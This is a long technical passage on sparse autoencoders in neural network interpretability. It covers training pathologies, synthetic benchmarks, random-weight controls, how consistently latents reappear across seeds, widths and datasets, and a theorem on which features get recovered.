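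They also describe how training can get stuck above zero loss. If the latents that respond to each feature are held fixed, the approximate loss is convex in the decoder for a given encoder and in the encoder for a given decoder, but not in both together. Training can therefore reach a *partial minimum*, where changing either the encoder or the decoder alone doesn't lower the loss.

In Tang and colleagues' example, one latent responds to two perpendicular features and reconstructs both as (½, ½), while a second latent is never active. The loss is 1, although two working latents could bring it to zero. They prove that every achievable way of dividing the features among latents has a corresponding partial minimum if some latent responds to more than one feature. A partial minimum isn't always a true local minimum, since changing the encoder and decoder together may still lower the loss. In this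 example, adjusting the first latent doesn't help, because the loss stays at 1 until the inactive latent starts responding.

Restarting inactive latents is a common way to escape solutions with high loss. Tang and colleagues found that it lowered the final loss of an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. It does not fix solutions that already have a low loss but contain the wrong directions.

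*Feature anchoring* adds a penalty that pulls some encoder and decoder directions towards directions known in advance. On synthetic data, where the anchors are true features, it raised the share of features that a TopK SAE recovered from 84.9% to 87.6%. For image representations from CLIP, the anchors were the average activations of 30 image classes. The share of class averages that a TopK SAE recovered rose from zero to 24%, which is far more classes than the 30 used as anchors. But this measures agreement with categories that the researchers chose. A class average may combine several features that the network represents separately, and anchoring would then teach the SAE the same mixture.

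### Could the network itself merge or split features?

A merged or split latent may accurately reflect how the network represents a concept. The network may represent "short" as a single unit whose direction already includes "starts with S", or it may have no general representation of punctuation. In the first case, the absorbed latent would describe the network better than the two separate latents a person would expect.

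Activations alone can't show whether the model uses a common "starts with S" feature or a compound "short" feature, because "short" always starts with S. The experiment on Gemma-2-2B adds causal evidence that the model uses the component of the "short" latent that lies along a direction shared with other S words. This favours a common "starts with S" feature but doesn't rule out a compound "short" feature that contains the shared direction. In either case, the SAE's "starts with S" latent misses tokens on which the model uses first-letter information.

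How often splitting and absorption occur in real SAEs is also weak evidence about how a network's features are structured. In simulations, SAEs merge features that are separate by construction. Dorrell concludes that splitting isn't evidence that networks lack hierarchies, since dictionary learning would split hierarchies even if they were there. By the same reasoning, splitting can't show that networks have them.

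Interventions could provide better evidence. If "short" contains a separate "starts with S" feature, replacing only that component with the one for another letter should change the model's answer about spelling without changing how it uses the word's meaning. If later layers respond only to the whole direction, the compound latent is the better description. Judging a latent only by how well it can be described wouldn't reveal the difference. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

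## Tests against known features and random dictionaries

An SAE can reach a lower training loss with wrong directions than with the network's real features, so a low loss doesn't show that it has recovered those features. Researchers therefore also check whether latents have clear descriptions, whether a single latent can detect a familiar concept, and whether changing latents changes the network's answers as intended. Two kinds of test show how far these checks can be trusted. In one, researchers generate activations from features they chose and count how many an SAE recovers. In the other, they replace part of the SAE or the network with random numbers and see whether scores on the checks drop.

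### Features recovered and variance explained

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions. The features were active independently of one another, about 20 at a time, with strengths close to 1. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct number of latents and L0.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data did contain enough information to learn the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. (TopK did worst in the synthetic experiment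 of Nelson and colleagues, but there the true codes took both signs.)

In a second version, features ranged in frequency from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Two SAEs can therefore have the same FVU, about 0.29 here, even if one recovers about five times as many features as the other.

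The feature frequencies account for much of this. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest half produce less than 1%. An SAE could miss that entire rarest half and lose almost none of its explained variance.

The test makes recovery hard by activating many features relative to the number of dimensions. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, random overlaps shift the reading for an inactive feature by about 0.45, twice as much as in the earlier example with 40 features in 768 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting could only be harder, because real features are also correlated. But real activations may have fewer active features per dimension, which would make recovery easier.

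### More realistic synthetic data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a benchmark whose 16,384 features imitate several suspected properties of real ones. The features have random directions in 768 dimensions, adjusted slightly to reduce overlap. Generating an activation takes four steps:

1. Draw a random number for each feature, with some correlation between features, and switch on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds make a few features common and most of them rare.
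2. Give each active feature a random strength.
3. Apply the hierarchy. There are 128 trees containing 10,880 of the features. A child can be active only when its parent is, siblings exclude one another, and a child's strength scales with its parent's.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a constant offset.

About 34 features are active at a time. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs presumably also have fewer latents than there are features. Since the true features are known, the benchmark can measure the average cosine similarity between matched latents and features. It also measures how well each latent's activity predicts whether its matched feature is active, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

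The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the true labels on the same activations, averaged 0.974 over the 4,096 most common features. The comparison favours regression, which could also use the labels to choose a threshold for each feature, but it shows that a linear map followed by a threshold can detect these features almost perfectly. The one-pass encoder is therefore not the main obstacle, at least for deciding when a feature is active. The training objective and the limited width are more likely causes of the SAEs' errors, since they encourage absorption and hedging.

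Explained variance was again a poor guide to how well the latents matched the features. Matryoshka SAEs had the most accurate latents despite poor reconstruction, while MP-SAE, which chooses latents by matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but inaccurate latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but MP-SAE explained more, although its latents matched the features less well. They conclude that its more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between directions. Iterative inference such as matching pursuit gives better codes when the dictionary is right, but here it seems to have improved reconstruction from a wrong one.

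These rankings depend on how the SAEs are trained. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and found the reverse for Matryoshka, which had the lowest average cosine of the four (0.31 at an L0 of 20, against 0.64 for TopK). The designs ranked in the same order there by explained variance as by recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had added a loss that revives inactive latents in Matryoshka SAEs, which may explain some of the difference.

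### Random directions on real activations

On a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using three controls:

- **Fixed decoder.** The dictionary columns keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Nearly fixed decoder.** The encoder learns freely, and each column can move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
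- **Fixed encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, while the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

They chose the nearly fixed decoder after noticing that reconstruction levels off early in training. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder columns were still close to their starting directions.

The evaluation used three tests besides reconstruction. For automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described latents and then predicted their activity. For probing, a classifier had to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from one or five latents. For causal editing, the researchers replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French.

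The best control scored about 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on single-latent probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But the best control differs from test to test, as the full results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 show.

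| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly fixed decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control matches the ordinary SAE on everything. The fixed decoder comes closest on probing but does much worse on editing, while the nearly fixed decoder matches the ordinary SAE on editing but falls 13 points short on five-latent probing. The best control is 3 points behind when probing with one latent and 5 points behind with five. With three training runs of each SAE, the 3-point gap is within the noise, but the 5-point gap probably isn't. Across this layer, another Gemma layer and one layer of Llama-3-8B, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent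 probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and explained significantly more variance in all 30.

The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because it can learn a good deal about the features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random column has essentially no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of any given feature, so no column can end up pointing exactly along one. But a column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Requiring columns to keep a cosine of 0.95 with their starting directions lowers the maximum cosine with a feature to about 0.3. Under that limit, editing still scored 0.68 and single-latent probing 0.64, so editing doesn't require accurate directions.

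### Which scores depend on the directions?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps to explain these results. It audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which supplied the probing and editing tests above. In one experiment, Chanin damaged a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. In one version he shuffled the decoder, so that each latent had another latent's direction but its activity was unchanged. In the other he randomised all the weights, which left nothing learned except a single threshold shared by all latents, set to keep L0 the same.

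| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so they can't detect a wrong dictionary. Unsurprisingly, an SAE with a fixed random decoder and a trained encoder does well on them. Editing does use the decoder, and on that test the fixed-decoder SAE scored 0.55 in the earlier experiment, well below the ordinary SAE but far above the 0.29 of the damaged ones. An encoder can evidently learn to make considerable use of random directions. In the audit, the fully random SAE did much worse than the trained one on all six tests, so the scores do depend on learning, but it still scored 0.744 on probing without any learning.

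Chanin also ran versions of the probing tests on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where he could compare the scores with the true features. Classifiers given 16 latents to detect a feature common enough for the SAE to learn had accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE. Yet the average cosine between matched latents and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. At a cosine of 0.56, only 31% of a latent's squared length lies along the true direction, but a few such latents can carry enough information to tell whether the feature is present. Probing scores tended to rise with the average cosine, but near the top of the scale they didn't distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

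Two other tests did worse. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents associated with an unwanted cue, such as gender in a profession classifier, and measures how much of the bias disappears. At its standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one category harms only that category's classifier. At its standard setting, the score had no correlation with the average cosine. When more latents were deleted, both scores fell as SAEs trained longer on Gemma, and Chanin recommends against using either test.

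Noise also makes similar designs hard to compare. When single-latent probing was repeated on one SAE with different random seeds, the scores varied enough that two single evaluations must differ by 0.035 to be distinguishable. With five latents, the threshold was 0.012. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

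### Editing a known circuit

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* provides evidence that learned directions do matter. It uses a task that researchers already understood how GPT-2 Small performs. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". The relevant parts of the network represent the repeated name, the other name and their order.

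The paper first builds a reference dictionary from labelled examples. For example, the direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that property minus the overall average. The researchers then change a property by subtracting one such direction and adding another. The model's answer after this edit matches, more than 80% of the time, its answer when they instead insert the activation from a sentence that has the new property.

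The SAE must make the same change by removing or adding only a few latents. A search picks the latents that bring the activation closest to the target, so the SAE doesn't have to use the researchers' concepts. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the other name, with two to six latents. SAEs with a fixed random decoder, trained on the same sentences, did much worse. The editing results on Gemma were different, perhaps because the circuit test limits how many latents can change, while the Gemma score doesn't depend on that number. A large enough set of random directions can approximate any change to an activation.

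Ordinary SAEs, trained on general web text, often needed 32 or more latents, and did no better than the random-decoder SAEs trained on the task. The comparison isn't clean, because training on the task gave the random-decoder SAEs an advantage. Still, an SAE trained in the usual way may fail a test of control even though many of its latents have clear interpretations.

Later results are mixed. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (2024) reports that better-tuned SAEs trained on the task came close to the reference dictionary. Edit success was more closely related to sparsity than to how well the reconstructions preserved the model's performance. The conference version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* also finds TopK SAEs competitive with the reference dictionary. But *SAGE* (2024) applied the test to SAEs for the network's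 main stream of activations and found a large gap. Reference dictionaries succeeded in over 90% of edits, while changing even 16 SAE latents often had little effect on the repeated name or the order of the names.

### Untrained networks and board games

Another control randomises the network rather than the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Automated interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, though the random networks scored lower in the smallest. Reconstruction was also often similar between trained and random networks.

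SAEs can find real structure even in a random network. The network still gives each token a consistent vector, so the identity of the current token remains a sparse variable that an SAE can find. When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by replacing the input vector with fresh noise every time a token appeared, interpretability fell to near chance.

The latents from trained and random networks differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A latent for a single token is easy to describe, so it scores well even though the random network has learned nothing about that token.

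Earlier work used networks trained to play chess and Othello. The moves determine the board position, so researchers can check whether latents correspond to facts such as a knight being on a particular square. These facts are only a partial ground truth, because the network may not represent the board in the same terms. According to Heap and colleagues, Adam Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted considerably more board structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues doubt that the result carries over to language, because a useful chess concept may be present in many positions, while individual concepts in language are usually rare.

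### What the controls can rule out

Each control tests a different inference from a good score.

| Control | What still learns | A score that doesn't drop can't show that |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random decoder | Encoder | the dictionary's directions are right |
| Fixed random encoder | Thresholds and decoder | latents have learned when to be active |
| Untrained network | The whole SAE | the network learned what the latents represent |

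When an SAE scores no better than a control, the result removes a reason to trust the SAE but isn't evidence that it is wrong. Even a perfect dictionary would score the same as a shuffled one on a test that ignores the decoder. Beating a random dictionary shows only that training found something useful, and the learned features could still be merged or split.

Tests with known features measure recovery directly, but only for features that researchers designed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies are, and that some real features may not be single directions. They set the overlap between features to the level they estimate for a billion random features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Their benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including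 that supervised classifiers outperform SAEs. This makes it more plausible that the designed features resemble real ones, although the same patterns could have other causes.

They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real network. This holds only if real features are at least as hard to recover in other respects, and a trained network might arrange its features so that they are easier to separate than random directions. The benchmark contains only sparse features and a constant offset, so anything an SAE leaves unexplained there is a failure to fit sparse features. Real activations may contain other structure that also ends up in the residual.

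## What changes when the autoencoder is retrained

On a real network, researchers can retrain an SAE with a different random seed, width or dataset and check which latents reappear. The reported share of latents that reappear ranges from 2% to 94%, partly because the SAEs differ and partly because researchers count matches differently.

### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 7 in one run may correspond to latent 2,041 in another. Researchers usually pair latents by the cosine similarity of their dictionary columns. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total similarity. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary takes less compute, but several latents can then have the same partner.

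Suppose two latents from run A have these cosines with two latents from run B:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both A₁ and A₂ have B₁ as their nearest neighbour, so at a threshold of 0.7 both count as matched. One-to-one matching pairs A₂ with B₁ and A₁ with B₂, because this gives a higher total similarity (0.8 + 0.3 rather than 0.9 + 0.1), and only the first pair passes the threshold. In practice, the choice of method matters little for SAEs of equal width. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found almost the same share of matched latents either way. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods matched nearly identical sets of latents.

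The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 allows matched latents to be up to about 46 degrees apart. The threshold is well above chance, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15. But it can miss latents that represent the same feature. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.64, so they don't count as a match.

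Small changes in the matching criterion can greatly change the result. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million. They matched latents separately by encoder weights and by dictionary columns. At 5 million tokens, both matchings chose the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% also had both cos similarities above 0.7. At 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. Agreement on a partner is weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature. In one moderately similar pair from a ReLU SAE, an automated description of the first latent mentioned medical topics, while the description of the second mentioned mathematical expressions and code.

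An average cosine similarity of 0.8 could mean that every pair of features has a similarity of 0.8, or that 80% of pairs are identical and the rest unrelated. Paulo and Belrose found something closer to the second case, with one cluster of very similar pairs and another of dissimilar ones.

Two dictionaries can also have latents that are active on exactly the same tokens but point in different directions, as in the "Python code" example. Peng and colleagues therefore compare activity separately, using the correlation between two latents' values across inputs. The two measures often agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, similarity of direction accounted for 87% of the variation in similarity of activity.

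Neither measure tests whether two latents affect the network in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of how removing each latent changes the output. On the image model DINOv2, the share that passes rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with both cosine similarities at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

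Other groups report much higher agreement:

| Source | SAE and network | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, 32,768 latents, Pythia-160M | Same partner, encoder and decoder cosines at least 0.7 | 42% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | TopK, 16,384 latents, Pythia-160M | Mean absolute cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | TopK, 16,384 latents, GPT-2 | Nearest neighbour's cosine at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
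| Leask and colleagues | ReLU, GPT-2 Small | Nearest neighbour's cosine above 0.7 | 94% of latents |

The first two results conflict less than they appear to, because Song and colleagues report an average instead of a count and used a dictionary half as wide. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so their 0.80 is close to a best case for their setup.

Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents between seeds. They point out that the SAEs in the 94% result were smaller than theirs and used ReLU. They also found that agreement between seeds fell as k increased and rose with longer training.

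Researchers disagree about how architecture affects consistency. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more consistent than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that the SAEs had different numbers of dead latents, which are almost never active. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on one layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

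| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose's claim about ReLU SAEs, but the ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately. Their stability also isn't strong evidence that they are right, because when several codes are equally good, an L1 penalty can lead every run to the same wrong one.

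Disagreement between runs can also overstate the problem when the dictionary has more latents than the data has features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 features. The match with the true features averaged 0.95, but the match between runs averaged 0.77. The first score counts only the best 80 latents, while the second averages over all 160, including spare latents that can learn different directions in each run. Two runs can therefore both recover every feature even though many of their latents differ. With 80 latents and 800 features, which is probably closer to a language model, the match fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

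Common latents reappear across training runs more reliably than rare ones. In the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues, latents active on fewer than about 2 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners in another run. The average was 0.84 for those active on 54 to 1,200 tokens per million, and 0.96 for the few active on more than about 27,000. Rarity doesn't fully explain why latents fail to reappear, since Paulo and Belrose found some frequently active latents with no match. Some unmatched latents also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its cosine with its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

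### Latents that don't come back

Retraining an SAE with a new seed can still produce many new latents after several runs. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained with different seeds and found that about 35% of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, that share levelled off at about 8%.

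To find out what the unstable latents are, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. Most latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though four times as many were removed to allow for their lower activity.

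The directions of the unstable latents were still concentrated in a region of activation space with an effective dimension of about 60–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The region they occupied in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs, so the runs seem to describe the same region with different sets of directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation, using activations generated from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty features had random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run. Latents for the other 20 came back only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did tend to find their plane. Twenty directions in a plane overlap so heavily that different sets of directions can fit the activations about equally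 well.

The simulation shows that this mechanism is sufficient to produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent in GPT-2. A region with 60% of the dimensions is also much less confined than a plane. Still, the result fits an observation in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that broad groups of related latents may be more consistent across seeds than individual latents.

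Stability also distinguishes a trained network from a random one, unlike automated interpretability scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high scores for their descriptions. Agreement between seeds therefore depends on structure that the network learned.

One remedy is to keep only the latents that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most repeatable ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But the further training moved some latents towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

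### Agreement built into the starting point

Runs can also agree because they started from the same point. In 2025, Thomas Fel and others proposed archetypal SAEs to make dictionaries more stable. In these SAEs, each dictionary column must be, or lie close to, a weighted average of representative points, usually the centres that k-means clustering finds in the activations.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every archetypal run starts with these centres as its dictionary, so any two runs are identical before training begins. They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting dictionary to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. Distance here is one minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement.

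| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When both started from the cluster centres, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed activations better. Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal SAEs from random dictionaries. Over 50 million tokens on Pythia-160M, the distance between runs, measured here from each latent to its nearest neighbour, fell from 0.88 to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. They tested only one language model layer and one class of images, and did not tune the settings, so the constraint might do better elsewhere.

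Cosine similarity can also be misleading when activations have a large mean. The cluster centres for Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, which fell to 0.002 after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Without that step, any method that keeps its columns near the mean looks more stable than it is.

Sharing a random seed can affect other comparisons too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably explains why another study found good matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

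### Wider dictionaries

If SAEs find a fixed list of features, a wider SAE should learn the same latents as a narrower one, plus new ones. Leask and colleagues tested this by *stitching*, which moves latents between SAEs of different widths. They used eight ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the reconstruction if the latent carried new information. The reconstruction got worse if the smaller SAE already represented that information, because it was then added twice.

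A latent's cosine similarity to its nearest latent in the smaller SAE predicted fairly well whether adding it would help. Adding a latent usually helped when the similarity was below 0.7, though for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B the dividing line was about 0.4. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new by this test. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no similar latent. Part of a small SAE's residual is therefore missing information that a larger dictionary can supply.

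The other latents had counterparts, but often not one-to-one. Some latents in the small SAE had split into several in the large one, while some in the large SAE each resembled several in the small one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE with nine latents can give every combination its own latent, which is sparser because only one has to be active, but it no longer has a latent for "blue".

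Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a *meta-SAE*, which treats the dictionary columns of another SAE as its data. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each of 49,152 columns. The column for "Einstein" broke down into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. GPT-4o-mini picked the correct original latent from five options 73% of the time when given only descriptions of that latent's parts. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of about the same width.

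Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. Small SAEs miss information, and large ones contain features that are combinations of simpler ones. They recommend choosing the SAE width to suit the task.

The evidence for incompleteness is strong, but it only shows that the small SAEs were too small. The meta-SAE gives less direct evidence that SAEs merge features. It explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving 45% that the parts didn't account for. A network might also represent Einstein as a separate feature whose direction overlaps with the one for scientists. Breaking the direction into parts can't distinguish this from an SAE that has merged several features.

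### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues propose a theory in which a fixed list of features exists even though SAEs of different widths learn different latents. They assume, as in their uniqueness theorem, that every activation is an exact sparse sum of feature directions. Their recovery principle describes an SAE with fewer latents than there are features.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature i is active, with the features numbered from most to least common. An SAE with m latents has room for the first m, and the *tail mass* is the total probability of the rest:

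$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots$$

The theorem states that for any required accuracy below 1, there is a constant C, the same for every width, such that the SAE recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

A feature counts as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine with the feature's direction above the required accuracy, and some latent predicts when the feature is active with an F1 score above that same value.

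A dictionary with the m most common features leaves out only the tail, so its average squared error is at most proportional to T(m). The same bound holds for any SAE whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, so it can't have a large error on a feature much more common than the whole tail. The proof then shows that for each set of common features, some set of latents must span almost the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces gives the individual directions.

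The theorem also requires the SAE to use the true number of active features, which must be the same for every input. Its dictionary must satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property (RIP), and no feature may nearly always accompany another. A second version of the theorem allows a general feature with two specific ones under it, but it guarantees only that latents are active at the right times and doesn't guarantee that their directions are right.

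Suppose $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with α > 1. The tail mass is then roughly proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$, and the condition becomes

$$i \le \left(\frac{\alpha-1}{C}\right)^{1/\alpha} m^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

With α = 2 and C = 1, the theorem guarantees the 64 most common features at a width of 4,096 and the 362 most common at 131,072. The number grows with width, but as a share of the dictionary it falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. The real C is unknown and could be much larger. At α = 1, which is close to how word frequencies are distributed in ordinary text, T(m) is proportional to ln(M/m), where M is the number of features. With C = 1, even the most common feature is not guaranteed unless the SAE has more than about M/2.7 latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is probably loose.

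### Tests on text-embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search and comparison. The SAEs had 512 to 131,072 latents and were trained on vectors from 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that common latents persist as width grows. Of the latents in SAEs of width 4,096, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Weighted by activity, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as predicted. But persistence across widths isn't enough to show that latents are features. Principal component analysis (PCA) would pass this test perfectly, because its first components stay the same however many are kept.

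The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data share the features common to both datasets, and here PCA does much worse than SAEs. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Pairs of SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions, while PCA shared at most 15% and typically about 1%. This is better evidence, though PCA is an easy baseline to beat because components with similar variance can rotate freely when the data change.

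The third prediction is that wide SAEs have latents for both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies with known labels: places, biological species and the first letters of words. SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents detected the categories best at every level.

Some general latents disappeared at medium widths and returned at larger ones. With 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" was active on 88% of those starting with "ap". At a width of 2,048 this fell to 34%, because another latent had taken over "ap" words, but at 131,072 it was 93%. However, the number of active latents, k, had also risen from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues kept k at 128 for every width, the drop did not occur, so the limit on active latents may have caused the splitting more than the width did.

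### Do the findings conflict?

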